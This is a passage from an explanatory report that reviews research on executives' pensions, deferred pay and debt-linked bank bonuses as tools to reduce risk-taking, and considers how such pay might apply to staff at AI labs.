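Lenders care a lot about which of these claims a chief executive holds. *Inside Debt and the Design of Corporate Contract* (Anantharaman, Fang and Gong, 2011) summarised an early draft of the study that tests this most directly. The study compared the terms of 1,462 new private loan facilities from 2006 to 2008 with the relative debt ratio of each borrower's chief executive. Where the ratio was higher, lenders charged less and attached fewer covenants, especially at firms with a high risk of default. Buyers of newly issued public bonds also accepted lower returns, but the ratio made no difference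 to bond covenants. The researchers suspected this was because covenants are less useful for monitoring borrowers in the bond market.

The published version of *Inside Debt and the Design of Corporate Debt Contracts* (2014) divides the chief executive's debt-like pay into three parts: the ordinary pension that also covers rank-and-file staff, the supplemental executive retirement plan (SERP), and other deferred pay. The whole improvement in loan terms came from SERPs. Ordinary pensions, which have some funding and security, had no similar effect. Neither did other deferred pay, which executives may be able to hold in shares or withdraw before retirement. Lenders also charged less when the executive could withdraw the money only after the loan was due.

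Companies with generous SERPs might simply be safer borrowers, so Anantharaman and colleagues used state income tax rates as an instrument, something that changes how much pay executives defer without directly changing what lenders charge. A chief executive in a high-tax state has more reason to postpone income, perhaps until after moving to a state with lower taxes. The results held, but the method fails if state taxes affect borrowing costs in some other way, for instance through the kind of company a state attracts.

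The difference between the three kinds of pay is harder to explain away. If SERPs were merely a sign of a steady, old-fashioned company, ordinary pensions should be too. *Executive Compensation Structure and Credit Spreads* (Colonnello, Curatola and Hoang, 2014) supports the same conclusion with a different test on US firms from 2006 to 2011, using a text-based measure of how well protected each chief executive's claim was. Inside debt was associated with cheaper insurance against the firm's default only when the inside debt was large and the executive had a high risk of losing it in bankruptcy.

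Both studies measure what lenders and investors expected chief executives to do, which may differ from what the executives did. The "other deferred pay" category mixed fixed-rate accounts with accounts that tracked shares, so its lack of effect isn't evidence that fixed, locked-in deferred cash has no effect. A lab would more plausibly offer that kind of cash than a SERP, but its effect hasn't been measured.

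### Where staff rank in a US bankruptcy

US bankruptcy law treats employees slightly better than other unsecured creditors. Section 507(a)(4) of the Bankruptcy Code gives priority to wages earned in the 180 days before a filing, up to $17,150 a person since April 2025. Pay the engineer earned five years earlier would normally fall outside that window. Even if a court treated all $140,000 as earned on a recent vesting date, and the engineer had no other unpaid wages, the priority would raise the engineer's recovery only from $56,000 to about $66,000.

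A company can also set aside money for deferred pay in a rabbi trust, where a trustee holds the assets but the company's creditors can claim them if it becomes insolvent. The trust does protect employees against a later management that refuses to pay. Because creditors can claim the assets, employees generally owe no income tax until they receive the money, and the plan still counts as unfunded. In a secular trust, creditors cannot claim the assets, so Colonnello and colleagues class it with the 401(k) as secured pay.

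Section 409A discourages companies from agreeing to set money aside for employees' deferred pay when the company's finances deteriorate. It treats assets restricted in this way as property the employee has already received, so the employee owes tax on them at once, even if creditors could still claim them. Moving the assets to a trust abroad has much the same result, unless the employee does nearly all of the work in that country. Section 409A also allows ordinary payments to begin only on a date or schedule set in advance, or after an event such as departure, disability, death, a takeover or an unforeseeable emergency.

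### The rule that excludes most employees

The biggest obstacle is the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), which protects workers from the risk of loss that makes inside debt work. Under the definition quoted in the Department of Labor's *Advisory Opinion 2025-03A* (2025), a scheme is a pension plan if it provides retirement income or results in employees deferring income until they leave or later. Unless an exemption applies, the employer must fund the plan and keep the assets in trust for the participants. If a lab gave all its engineers a pension of this kind, the money would survive the lab's bankruptcy, so the pension would give them no new reason to fear default.

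ERISA exempts SERPs from its funding, vesting and trust rules because they are unfunded and mainly for "a select group of management or highly compensated employees." The act sets no maximum size for the group. In *Demery v. Extebank* (2000), a federal appeals court accepted a plan open to about 15 percent of a bank's staff but said that was at or near the upper limit. Fifteen percent of Anthropic's 5,300 employees would be roughly 800 people.

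High pay alone may not qualify an employee for the exemption. In a 1990 opinion, the Labor Department said the exemption was for people with enough influence to shape the terms of their own deferred pay. A senior researcher whom several labs are trying to hire might have that influence, but a newly hired engineer probably would not.

A lab could give a bonus to more of its staff by paying it while they still work there. A Labor Department regulation excludes bonuses from the definition of a pension unless the employer "systematically" defers them until employment ends or later, or uses them to provide retirement income. The law firm Verrill explains that this test is narrower than the one for other deferred pay, which covers any plan that results in such a deferral.

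Morgan Stanley has used this approach for its financial advisers. It defers between 1.5 and 15.5 percent of their incentive pay, three-quarters of it as an unsecured cash award that pays out six years after the grant and the rest as stock that vests after four. The cash award's value follows notional investments that the adviser selects, so it is not strictly fixed. Advisers generally lose the cash award if they resign before the payment date or break the firm's rules. People still at the firm received 85.3 percent of the cash paid on awards from 2009 to 2017. The Labor Department concluded in September 2025 that the scheme was a bonus program and not a pension.

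The courts may disagree with the Labor Department's opinion. Three former Morgan Stanley advisers sued the following month, arguing that it contradicted two court decisions (Stempel, *Former Morgan Stanley advisers sue US Labor Department*, 2025). In March 2026, the government asked a judge to dismiss the case, arguing that the opinion was not a final agency action and that the advisers had not shown it harmed them (Bloomberg Law, *DOL Seeks to Toss Suit Over Advisory Opinion on Morgan Stanley*, 2026).

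An AI lab that used deferred bonuses would have to decide whether engineers who resign keep the money. If they could still collect it after five years, the lab might end up paying many former employees, and the scheme would look more like a pension. If they lost it, the scheme would look more like a bonus but, like a retention bonus, would have little influence on anyone who plans to leave.

Section 409A would also help less, because it generally doesn't cover pay that employees receive soon after it vests. So the contract itself would have to stop the lab from paying everyone early when bankruptcy was near. Jackson and Honigsberg suggested requiring creditors to approve any such change, but the practitioners they interviewed knew of no company that had given creditors that right. A lab with few lenders would have to give that right to someone else.

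## What studies of executives' pensions and deferred pay have found

Economists have tested the theory mostly on the chief executives of large US companies, because those companies must publish what they pay them. Before 2007, according to *Deferred Compensation, Risk, and Company Value* (Wei and Yermack 2010), anyone who wanted to know what a chief executive's pension was worth had to gather figures from several sources and do the actuarial calculations themselves. Most companies also didn't have to say whether their executives had deferred any pay. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US listed companies, changed the disclosure rules at the end of 2006, and much of the research uses the figures that companies then began to report.

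*Pay Me Later* (Sundaram and Yermack, 2005) reports that General Electric owed Jack Welch $170 million in pension and deferred pay when he retired as chief executive. In his last nine years in the job, his inside debt (pension and deferred pay) never exceeded 27 percent of his equity (shares and options). Among the 244 companies that Wei and Yermack studied, chief executives had an average of $9.9 million in inside debt and an average ratio of inside debt to equity of 0.25.

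Under the same assumptions as before, the formula gives an employee with that ratio a highest acceptable chance of failure of 14.8 percent, compared with 16.7 percent for someone who holds only shares. So even if the theory is right, a typical chief executive's inside debt should have only a modest effect. If a lab paid a quarter of each new stock grant as deferred cash, the new pay would have a similar ratio, 0.33, but staff who already hold a lot of equity would have a much lower ratio overall.

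### Default risk and market prices

Sundaram and Yermack estimated the pensions of chief executives at 237 of the largest US companies from 1996 to 2002. They measured risk by each company's distance to default, which is the number of standard deviations by which its assets would have to fall in value to push it into default:

distance to default = (value of assets − default point) ÷ (volatility × value of assets)

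The default point is the company's short-term debt plus half of its long-term debt. Volatility is the standard deviation of yearly percentage changes in the value of the company's assets. The average company was about three standard deviations from default.

In 13 percent of the observations, the chief executive's relative debt ratio was above 1, and these companies were 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations further from default than the others. If asset values followed a bell curve, moving from 3 to 3.35 standard deviations from default would cut the yearly chance of default from about 1 in 740 to about 1 in 2,500. Real companies fail more often than a bell curve implies, so these odds are only illustrative, but they suggest that a large proportional fall in default risk can be very small in absolute terms.

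A company that borrows little will tend to have both a high relative debt ratio and a low risk of default, whatever its chief executive does. Sundaram and Yermack adjusted for borrowing and also tried a measure that leaves out the company's debt, the chief executive's pension divided by their shares and options. The link remained, but it looks much weaker. An increase of 1 in this ratio was associated with being 0.14 standard deviations further from default. Welch's ratio varied by only 0.2 in nine years, which would correspond to less than 0.03 standard deviations.

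Sundaram and Yermack also dropped 81 of their 1,659 observations because the company had almost no debt, and they assumed such companies would never default. They would have left out an AI lab with very little borrowing.

Wei and Yermack studied how investors reacted when 244 non-financial companies disclosed their chief executives' inside debt under the new rules in early 2007. They tracked the prices of the companies' shares and 1,010 of their bonds on the day of the announcement and the next trading day. Among the 29 percent of companies whose chief executive had a relative debt ratio above 1, a higher ratio was associated with rising bond prices and falling share prices. Shareholders lost more than bondholders gained, so the companies as a whole lost value. The cost of insuring their debt against default also fell, and their share and bond prices fluctuated less over the next 90 days.

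The evidence that share prices fell is weaker than the evidence that bond prices rose. When Wei and Yermack averaged the price changes at companies with a ratio above 1, only the rise in bond prices was statistically significant. The loss to shareholders appeared only in regressions that accounted for how high the ratio was and what else the companies had announced.

More recent evidence, however, suggests that inside debt may benefit shareholders. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Corporate Insiders Perceive CEO Inside Debt* (2024), by Eric Brisker and two co-authors, reports that corporate insiders bought more of their company's shares when its chief executive had more inside debt relative to equity. The link held only for trades that seemed to draw on inside knowledge, and it was stronger at companies in financial distress. Brisker and his co-authors think the insiders expected inside debt to benefit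 shareholders. A recent drop in the share price could also explain the link, because it would raise the chief executive's ratio of inside debt to equity and might tempt insiders to buy. The researchers controlled for many other influences on insider trading, but this one is hard to rule out.

The two findings may be compatible. Most of the companies in Wei and Yermack's study were large and had good credit ratings, so their shareholders had little to gain from extra caution. In a company close to bankruptcy, a chief executive who protects its remaining assets may help shareholders as well as lenders, if the lenders respond by giving the company more time.

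### Borrowing, cash and behaviour in the banking crisis

In their 2012 paper *Seeking Safety*, Cassell, Huang and two co-authors looked for the decisions behind the lower risk. They studied companies in the S&P 1500, an index of listed US firms, and tried four versions of the relative debt ratio. Where the ratio was higher, the share price was less volatile afterwards. According to their summary, *CEO Inside Debt Holdings and the Riskiness of Firm Investment*, this was partly because these companies had more cautious policies. They borrowed less, kept more working capital (assets they could quickly turn into cash), operated in more lines of business, and spent less on research and development.

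The result on borrowing is the least secure because the company's debt is part of the ratio. Brisker and Wang note that Cassell and colleagues themselves urged caution about this result. Brisker and Wang applied their own measure, which leaves out the firm's borrowing, to US firms from 2007 to 2013. They found that a one-standard-deviation rise in inside debt went with a 1.7-percentage-point fall in the firm's debt ratio.

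Brisker and Wang also estimated how much debt shareholders would want each firm to have. Chief executives with a lot of inside debt were faster than others to reduce the firm's debt when it was above this estimate, and slower to borrow when it was below. More than 80 percent of the firms were below the estimate, so shareholders at most firms probably did not want the extra caution.

Sundaram and Yermack had found that more indebted companies gave their chief executives more debt-like pay. This seems to contradict the finding above, but a company might grant such pay because it has borrowed heavily, and its chief executive might then pay down some of the debt. Sundaram and Yermack also expected chief executives with large pensions to pay out less to shareholders, since every dividend leaves less money for creditors. After accounting for the chief executives' shares and options, they found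 no clear effect on payouts.

*Inside Debt and Bank Risk* (Van Bekkum, 2016) compared the inside debt that top executives at 319 US banks and other lenders held at the end of 2006 with how those firms fared during the 2007–2009 financial crisis. Between July 2007 and March 2009, the average bank's shares lost 53 percent of their value. The loss was 8 percentage points smaller where the chief executive's relative debt ratio was one standard deviation higher.

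Van Bekkum measured the ratio on a logarithmic scale, so one standard deviation means a ratio about nine times as high, for example 3 instead of the median of 0.34. Doubling the ratio went with a loss only about 2.5 points smaller. The results for chief financial officers were similar.

Banks with little inside debt had also gained more in the years before the crisis. Their better results in the boom and worse results in the crash look more like a difference in risk than in quality of management. If inside debt were just a sign of good management, one would expect banks with little of it to do worse in both periods.

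Some of the evidence concerns decisions the banks made before the crash. In the first half of 2007, banks were expanding with repurchase agreements, a form of short-term borrowing that later dried up. Among 100 banks with data, this borrowing grew by an average of 11 percent, and doubling the chief executive's ratio was associated with growth almost 6 percentage points slower. Banks with more inside debt later had fewer bad property loans and smaller write-downs, and they earned less of their income from fees.

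Van Bekkum also found that the links with losses and volatility were stronger at banks with above-median leverage. This fits the earlier argument that a firm with few creditors has little scope for risk-shifting. The bank results therefore may not apply to an AI lab that has borrowed little.

### Why the pattern could arise even if pensions change nothing

An old electricity company with steady income can promise pensions that it will probably be able to pay, which may well attract careful managers who want a secure retirement. A young biotechnology company has little cash and pays in shares, which attracts people who like taking risks. The chief executive with the larger pension would then run the safer firm, even if the pension had not influenced any of their decisions.

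Every study in this area has a selection problem to some degree, because companies and executives with more inside debt also differ in other ways that may affect risk-taking. Wei and Yermack note that inside debt is more common at larger companies in slow-growing sectors such as manufacturing, utilities and transport. In Sundaram and Yermack's data, 7 percent of chief executives aged 51 to 55 had a relative debt ratio above 1, compared with 22 percent of those aged 61 to 65, and older people may be more cautious for reasons unrelated to pay. Executives also have some choice over how much pay to defer, and they may defer more when they already believe the company is safe.

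Sundaram and Yermack, and later Brisker and Wang, partly addressed this problem by comparing each company with itself over time, rather than comparing, say, an electricity company with a biotechnology company. But a chief executive's pension usually grows as retirement approaches, and the company may be maturing too. This method therefore doesn't separate the effect of a larger pension from the effect of an older chief executive.

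Wei and Yermack avoid much of this by using the 2007 disclosures. The pensions already existed, and share and bond prices already reflected whatever investors knew about each company's safety. The disclosures revealed how much each company owed its chief executive. Wei and Yermack also read all 244 documents and adjusted for other announcements in them, such as new directors or the chief executive's personal use of company aircraft. This is good evidence that investors expected inside debt to make executives cautious, though investors can be wrong. The link with bond prices also grew stronger for months afterwards, but the last of those months overlapped with the start of the credit crisis, when the bonds of safer companies would have held up better anyway.

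Van Bekkum measured pay before a crisis that almost nobody expected, so banks could not have changed pay in response to it. Safer banks could still have offered larger pensions all along. He therefore tried using the executive's age as an instrument, much as Anantharaman and colleagues had used state tax rates. The table gives the probability that chance alone would produce a link as strong as the one he found, so lower figures are stronger evidence for the theory.

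| Outcome during the crisis | Chief executives, ordinary comparison | Chief executives, using age | Finance chiefs, ordinary comparison | Finance chiefs, using age |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loss of stock-market value | Under 0.1% | 7.8% | 0.1% | 3.3% |
| Share price volatility | 0.7% | 39.3% | 4.2% | 13.3% |
| Loss on a very bad day | 0.4% | 40.7% | 2.6% | 9.0% |
| Average loss on the worst days | 1.4% | 36.8% | 3.0% | 13.4% |

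Most of the evidence for chief executives disappears when instruments are used. The estimates for volatility and for average losses on the worst days are even slightly opposite to what the theory predicts. Van Bekkum also used one-sided tests, which count only results in the predicted direction. The more usual two-sided test, which allows for a link in either direction, would double the p-values. Instruments make estimates less precise, so the effect could be real but too small to detect with fewer than 300 banks.

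Age is an odd choice of instrument when the worry is that older executives are more careful whatever their pay. Van Bekkum argued that research on age and risk-taking is mixed, and that older bankers might even be worse at modern risk management. That gives reason to doubt the direction of the bias, but it doesn't show that age has no effect of its own on risk-taking.

Van Bekkum dealt more successfully with the problem of banks that disappeared during the crisis. About 17 percent of the banks failed, were taken over or lost their stock-market listing, and leaving them out could have made the kind of bank they belonged to look better than it was, so he included their final share prices. He also added banks that gave their top executives no inside debt, bringing the total to 429, and found that banks whose chief executive had a pension lost 9.5 percentage points less than banks whose chief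 executive had none. He presented these checks as an improvement on earlier working papers about inside debt and bank risk, including one by Bennett, Güntay and Unal.

A pension freeze offers a different kind of test because it changes pay within the same company. The employer stops staff from earning further pension but normally leaves what they have already earned. *Cannot Afford to Let Go* (Gonzalez, Hagendorff and Voulgaris, 2018) reports that Choy, Lin and Officer (2014) found that several measures of company risk rose in the years after a freeze. Lasting differences between companies can't explain this rise. However, companies choose when to freeze their pensions. A company might do so because it is short of money or because new managers want to grow faster, and either could raise its risk even without a freeze.

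Gonzalez and colleagues studied chief executives who had retired. A retired chief executive with an unfunded pension remains a creditor of the company, sometimes for decades, but no longer has a career there to protect. They examined 438 retirements between 2007 and 2011. The average retiree had a pension claim of more than $10 million, about $6 million of it unfunded. The larger the claim, the less the next chief executive's pay tended to reward risk. On average, a rise of one percentage point in share-price volatility added $111,000 to the value of a successor's shares and options, but it added less when the retiree had a large pension.

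The link between large pensions and cautious successors came entirely from SERPs, the unfunded pensions that also accounted for the better loan terms in Anantharaman and colleagues' study. Ordinary pensions and other deferred pay made no detectable difference. The link disappeared when the plan let the retiree withdraw money early, and it was stronger when the retiree had sat on the committee that nominates directors. The effect of early withdrawal rights is hard to explain if cautious companies simply liked both large pensions and cautious successors.

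Even so, Gonzalez and colleagues say readers should mainly treat their results as correlations. They tried using local divorce rates and house-price growth as instruments. Executives may prefer to be paid sooner where divorce is common, because couples usually have to share a pension on divorce, and where house prices are rising, because they may want to buy property. But house prices also reflect the local economy, which could affect how a board wants its new chief executive to behave.

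### Alces and Galle's case against inside debt

Alces and Galle doubted that boards use inside debt to control risk. They reasoned that if boards did, companies with more borrowing would give their executives more inside debt, because those companies' lenders most need reassurance. They collected their own data on chief executives' pensions and deferred pay and found relatively little sign of this. Inside debt depended more on who sat on the board, how much power the managers had, and what obligations the company had built up in the past. They concluded that the people best placed to judge inside debt had not found it a useful tool.

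Some researchers read pensions as evidence for the managerial power theory, which holds that executives use their influence over the board to take more from the company than shareholders would willingly pay. Pensions were well suited to this under the disclosure rules in force until 2007. Shareholders could see a salary of $2 million, but few could have worked out that the executive's pension had grown by several million dollars in the same year. Companies also had innocent reasons to offer pensions. Executives pay no tax on them until they receive the money, and many companies calculate them with a standard formula based on salary and years of service.

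Alces and Galle consider executives who already have to weigh salary, bonuses, shares and several batches of options. Debt adds one more thing to weigh, and its value depends on the company's solvency, which is difficult to judge. Drawing on behavioural economics, they argue that people can't keep recalculating how each decision affects such a package, so they take mental shortcuts. These may make all of their decisions worse, including those unrelated to risk. An obvious shortcut would be to think of a pension as savings, as most people do, and never ask what it would be worth in a bankruptcy. The pension would then have no effect on how cautious the executive is.

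They also object that creditors don't all want the same thing. A bank whose loan is due in six months mostly needs the company to survive until then, while someone who holds its 20-year bonds cares whether it will still be sound in two decades. An executive with inside debt has no clear way to decide whose interests should come first. And because the company's finances keep changing, the board would have to keep adjusting the mix, which would complicate the package further.

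Part of this critique concerns why boards grant inside debt, not what it does. An executive who got a pension by bullying the board still loses money if the company fails. If boards grant pensions with little thought for risk, then the pattern can't be explained by companies that plan to be careful choosing pay that encourages caution. Other explanations remain, because a chief executive powerful enough to secure a large pension may also prefer to avoid risk and difficult decisions.

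Company boards' judgment of inside debt is less relevant to an AI lab, which would use it to benefit people outside the company. Boards answer mainly to shareholders, and Wei and Yermack found that shareholders lost money when executives had large amounts of inside debt. A board could therefore avoid inside debt because it works.

The data are also more mixed than Alces and Galle's conclusion suggests. Sundaram and Yermack found that more indebted companies gave their chief executives more debt relative to equity. Alces and Galle themselves found that boards with more independent directors used more inside debt, which doesn't fit well with the theory that pensions result from weak boards. They attributed this to the directors' own preference for safety, but a board that prefers safety and pays its chief executive in debt is behaving much as the theory of inside debt predicts.

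Executives clearly notice when their pensions become payable. Among 63-year-old chief executives in Sundaram and Yermack's data, 27 percent a year retired voluntarily if their full pension was available, compared with 8 percent if it wasn't. Mandatory retirement ages probably explain some of the gap. Boards noticed too, and gave those who stayed on about 50 cents of extra pay for each dollar of pension they gave up.

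A payment date is easier to notice than a small chance of bankruptcy. Only in Enron's last weeks did its executives understand that their retirement money was at risk. Gonzalez and colleagues' finding about early withdrawal is better evidence that executives notice the risk, since it suggests that some retired executives worried about default while the company was still healthy. But those executives had millions of dollars at stake and had known the company's accounts for years. An engineer owed $140,000 in five years might never think about default unless the lab explained the risk every year. The lab's promise would at least be simpler than the packages Alces and Galle had in mind.

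### Less research, but which research?

Of Cassell and colleagues' results, the lower spending on research matters most for AI labs, because research is most of what a lab does. Inside debt would achieve much of its purpose if it made a lab's leaders slower to train larger and riskier models, but it would do harm if it made them cut the teams that test models for dangerous behaviour.

The finding is not very secure. Sundaram and Yermack plotted combined research and capital spending against the size of the chief executive's pension, and spending fell as pensions rose. But the relationship was not statistically significant in their regressions, and it seemed to come from a few chief executives with exceptionally large pensions. Cassell and colleagues had only three years of data, so they had little chance to see how a given company changed over time.

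The link between pensions and lower research spending also has rival explanations. Mature manufacturers and utilities tend to offer pensions, and many of them do little research. Older studies found that chief executives cut research in their last years in office to raise reported profits, and with them their final bonuses. Their pensions are also largest in those years. Acquisitions could have a similar effect, since Cassell and colleagues found that companies with more inside debt were more diversified. If a software company buys a chain of warehouses, its research spending falls as a share of its size even if it cancels no projects.

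The arithmetic flaw in the relative debt ratio probably doesn't explain why Cassell and colleagues found that high ratios go with less research. Research-heavy companies tend to borrow little, which pushes the ratio up, so the flaw alone would make high ratios go with more research.

Even if inside debt reduces research, total spending doesn't show which projects companies cut. One drug company might drop a speculative new treatment while another cuts trials that check an existing drug for side effects, and the two cuts could look identical in the accounts. At an AI lab, a single figure for research could include both the cost of training a new model and the salaries of the people who test it.

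The theory suggests that a creditor would protect research that makes a failed project less ruinous for the company, so people with inside debt should favour it. Such research is like the precaution in the earlier example, which helped the firm's creditors by leaving it worth more after a failed gamble but was worth nothing to its shareholders.

Suppose instead that the same firm, which owes 60 and has equal chances of ending up worth 150 or 30, spends 1 on research that protects only the public. It then ends up worth 149 or 29. The creditors receive 60 or 29, so they lose 0.5 on average, and so do the shareholders. Neither group has a financial reason to pay for the research, so swapping an employee's shares for debt wouldn't give the employee one. Cassell and colleagues' result on working capital suggests that executives respond to inside debt by holding on to cash, and such executives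 might see this research as an easy saving.

To find out which of these happens, researchers would need budgets for individual projects. At a lab, they could compare the computing time and staff used to train larger models with those used to test them, before and after a change in pay.

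## Bank bonuses built to lose value in a crisis

Most of the companies in those studies had promised pensions for reasons that had little to do with risk. After the financial crisis of 2007–2009, economists and regulators proposed addressing risk deliberately, through bonuses that bankers would lose if their bank got into serious trouble. A few financial firms later paid such bonuses, and thousands of Credit Suisse bankers lost theirs when the Swiss government rescued the bank in March 2023.

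### Why regulators turned to bankers' pay

Risk-shifting is a bigger problem at banks than at most firms because banks borrow so much. *Executive Compensation and Risk Taking* (Bolton, Mehran and Shapiro, 2010) puts debt at about 40 percent of the average non-financial firm's funding and at least 90 percent of a financial institution's. Suppose a bank is worth 100 and owes 92, and its managers take a gamble equally likely to leave it worth 110 or 88. On average, the bank loses 1 and its creditors lose 2, but its shares rise from 8 to 9. The bank's creditors start losing money once its value has fallen by 8 percent, compared with 40 percent for the earlier firm, which owed 60.

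Lenders normally charge more when they expect such a gamble. The law professor Frederick Tung pointed out in *Bonding Bankers* (2010) that insured depositors have no reason to do so, because the government covers their losses. If a bank's other lenders expect a rescue, they also stop charging for the risk. Taxpayers then bear the average loss of 2, and shareholders have little reason to keep the managers from gambling.

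Some evidence also suggested that pay had made things worse. Kogut and Harnal (2011), in *Did Executive Compensation Encourage Extreme Risk-taking in Financial Institutions?*, estimated the probability of default at 117 financial firms from 1995 to 2008. Default was more likely where executives received more shares and options, and less likely where they received more in cash bonuses. This finding has the same selection problem as the pension studies.

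### A fixed sum that disappears in a rescue

The Squam Lake Working Group's *Regulation of Executive Compensation in Financial Services* (2010) set out the simplest design. The group, made up of academic economists, wanted regulators to make large banks hold back part of each senior manager's pay as a fixed dollar amount, for example 20 percent of total pay for five years. It opposed any limit on how much bankers earn.

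Managers would lose all the held-back money if the bank went bankrupt or accepted extraordinary government help, such as a capital injection or an unusual guarantee of its debts. Routine borrowing from the Federal Reserve would not count. In a bankruptcy, managers could collect only after every other creditor had been paid in full, so the money would help cover those creditors' losses. Managers who resigned would still have to wait the full five years.

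The holdback should deter risk more strongly than ordinary debt because managers would lose all of it. With a recovery rate of zero instead of 40 percent, the employee with 5 in shares and 5 in deferred pay would accept a failure risk of at most 9.1 percent, down from 11.1 percent.

The same feature becomes a weakness once a bank is close to failure. A sum that is lost in full at a trigger then does nothing to deter a last desperate bet, like the bonus for staying solvent that Edmans and Liu criticised. The Squam Lake economists expected managers of troubled banks to seek a way out instead, for example by raising private capital or finding a buyer before they needed the government. That seems plausible while a private solution still exists, but much less so in the final days.

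*The Case for Convertible Equity-Based Pay* proposes a way to give managers some incentive to save a troubled bank. They would hold shares in normal times, and the shares would convert into subordinated debt (debt that ranks below the bank's other borrowing) after a warning sign such as a steep fall in the share price. The conversion would be at a discount, so managers would lose some money at once, but their debt would be worth more if they saved more of the bank.

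### Pay that follows the market's view of default

Tung proposed paying bank executives partly in the same subordinated bonds that the bank sells to the public. These bonds fall in price when investors think the bank has become riskier, so executives would start losing money long before any failure. If the bank failed, bondholders would recover nothing until all depositors had been repaid. Executives would bear these losses alongside outside investors, who have their own reasons to watch the bank.

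Under Tung's plan, a bank might issue six-year bonds every two years and give its executives some of each issue. The executives would have to keep the bonds for much of their term but could sell some periodically, so they would care about both the bank's distant future and its current bond price. Tung thought regulators would struggle to set the right mix of debt and shares for every bank, so he preferred lower deposit insurance premiums for banks that adopted such pay.

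Paying an executive in subordinated bonds deters risk-taking only if the government would let bondholders lose money. If everyone expects a rescue that protects them, the bonds' price barely moves when the bank takes more risk. In Thanassoulis and Tanaka's theoretical model, in *Optimising pay regulations to correct for too-big-to-fail*, shareholders of a bank that may be too big to fail choose pay that encourages the executive to shift risk onto taxpayers. Paying the executive partly in debt does not fix this if debt markets are well informed. Clawbacks, which take back pay the executive has already received, can fix it in the model, but not on their own.

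Bolton and colleagues would avoid handing out debt at all. They proposed tying part of a chief executive's pay to the price of a credit default swap, a contract that insures its buyer against a firm's default. The yearly price of this insurance, also called a spread, is high when the market thinks default is likely. In simplified form:

pay = salary + value of shares + *m* × (benchmark spread − bank's own spread)

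The multiplier *m* controls how much the executive loses as the bank's spread rises. In the model, *m* should equal the executive's fraction of the shares times the amount the bank owes, which is another form of Jensen and Meckling's matching rule.

In the earlier example, the firm was worth 100 and owed 60. The original gamble cost its creditors 15 on average, or 25 percent of the debt, so the insurance should also cost about 25 percent of the debt. For a manager with 1 percent of the shares, *m* is 0.6, and the gamble reduces pay by 0.15 while adding only 0.05 to the value of the shares. Someone who held 1 percent of the debt would also lose 0.15, but the manager's pay falls as soon as the market notices the gamble, even if the gamble later succeeds.

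Bolton and colleagues argued that this would cost a bank less than deferred cash, because executives value money less when they have to wait for it. It would also avoid some tax problems. An executive paid in debt might owe income tax on it immediately but not be allowed to sell any of it to pay the bill.

One suggested benchmark for a bank's spread was the average for other banks. Suppose an executive loses $500 for every basis point, or hundredth of a percentage point, by which the bank's spread exceeds that average. If the bank's spread is 280 and the average is 200, the executive loses $40,000. But if all banks became equally risky and the average also rose to 280, the executive would lose nothing, even though the danger to the public would be greater.

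Swap prices also reacted late to the financial crisis. Bolton and colleagues acknowledged that 18 large American institutions began to lose market value relative to their assets in late 2006, but that their average swap spread did not react until the second quarter of 2007. It then rose from about 20 to 280 basis points within a year. Pay tied to the spread would have fallen before most of the bailouts, but after the banks had bought the bad loans.

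Bolton and colleagues used the same 2007 disclosures as Wei and Yermack to test whether investors believe debt-like pay makes banks safer. They compared chief executives' pensions and deferred pay at 27 banks with the two-day change in each bank's spread. Spreads fell about 2.6 percent more at banks whose chief executive had above-median deferred pay relative to equity, or roughly half a basis point on a spread of 20 basis points. Above-median pensions made no detectable difference. The sample was too small to adjust for other differences between the banks. None of these executives was paid according to the spread, so the test provides little evidence about how the proposed scheme would change behaviour.

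Bolton and colleagues also doubted that shareholders would adopt their scheme without pressure from regulators. A bank could borrow cheaply by promising lenders that its executive's pay would discourage risk, then rewrite the executive's contract. And if depositors and other lenders don't charge riskier banks more, shareholders gain nothing by reassuring them.

### Charging senior staff for fines

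Dudley, then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, was concerned with misconduct as well as failure. Fines on the largest American banks had passed $100 billion since 2008, and shareholders had paid them. In *Enhancing Financial Stability by Improving Culture in the Financial Services Industry*, Dudley (2014) proposed taking a large part of any big fine from the deferred pay of senior managers and "material risk-takers", staff whose decisions can seriously damage the bank. Shareholders would pay the rest. He called this deferred pay a performance bond and compared it to a tenant's security deposit.

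Misconduct can take years to come to light, so Dudley suggested that staff wait five years before the money begins to vest and then receive it in equal parts over another five. The most senior people would have the most at stake. If a fine used up much of the pool, the bank would defer more of everyone's current pay until the pool was full again. If the bank failed, the money would help to recapitalise it.

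The other designs impose a loss when a bank comes close to default, or when investors think it might. Dudley's design imposes a loss when the authorities find out that a bank has harmed other people and fine it, even if the bank is solvent. This comes closer to making staff pay for damage to outsiders.

Staff would also lose money over things they had no part in. Dudley saw this as an advantage because people would watch their colleagues and raise concerns early. Leaving would not protect them, so someone who knew of a problem would do better to stay and fix it. But once misconduct has happened, everyone in the pool has a reason to keep it from the authorities. Dudley wanted regulators to go easier on banks that report themselves promptly, and the scheme would probably need that leniency to be generous and predictable.

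### What AIG and UBS paid

AIG made an early attempt to use these ideas by granting bonus units whose value mostly followed that of its junior debt. The plan covered the 25 highest-paid executives, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *AIG Links Executive Pay to Company Debt*, and the US official who supervised pay at bailed-out firms approved it. Edmans and Liu cited it as a recent example of debt pay.

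The units tied executives to AIG only briefly. AIG said in a regulatory filing that they would vest on the day of the grant and pay out in cash in three yearly instalments, starting after one year. The debt of a company in such trouble can also behave much like shares, because holders of bonds that trade well below face value gain when the company recovers. The units therefore rewarded a turnaround as well as caution. The pay order for 2011 tied the stock salaries of AIG's top executives to AIG's common stock alone.

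UBS, Switzerland's largest bank, introduced its deferred contingent capital plan for bonuses earned in 2012. Staff received contingent capital awards, which are deferred bonuses that pay interest like a bond but become worthless if the bank's capital falls too low or the bank needs a rescue. UBS staff had to wait five years for the money but could receive interest each year. They would lose the award if the bank's core capital fell below 7 percent of its assets, counting risky assets more heavily than safe ones. The threshold for executive board members was 10 percent, so if capital declined, they would lose their awards before other staff did.

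### The Credit Suisse awards

Credit Suisse, then Switzerland's second-largest bank, began granting contingent capital awards to staff ranked director or managing director in 2014, according to The Irish Times' *Credit Suisse staff prepare to sue regulator Finma over lost bonuses* (2023). The bank modelled the awards on additional tier 1 (AT1) bonds, which banks sell to investors on the understanding that the bonds will absorb losses in a crisis.

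The awards typically made up 10 to 15 percent of a manager's bonus, vested after three years and paid interest twice a year, according to a news report reposted by Today in the Markets. More than 5,000 people received them in 2021, the last year the bank granted them. The Swiss Times' *CS employees sue for revoked bonuses* gives the total outstanding at the end of 2022 as 360 million Swiss francs. If there were still about 5,000 holders, the average was around 72,000 francs.

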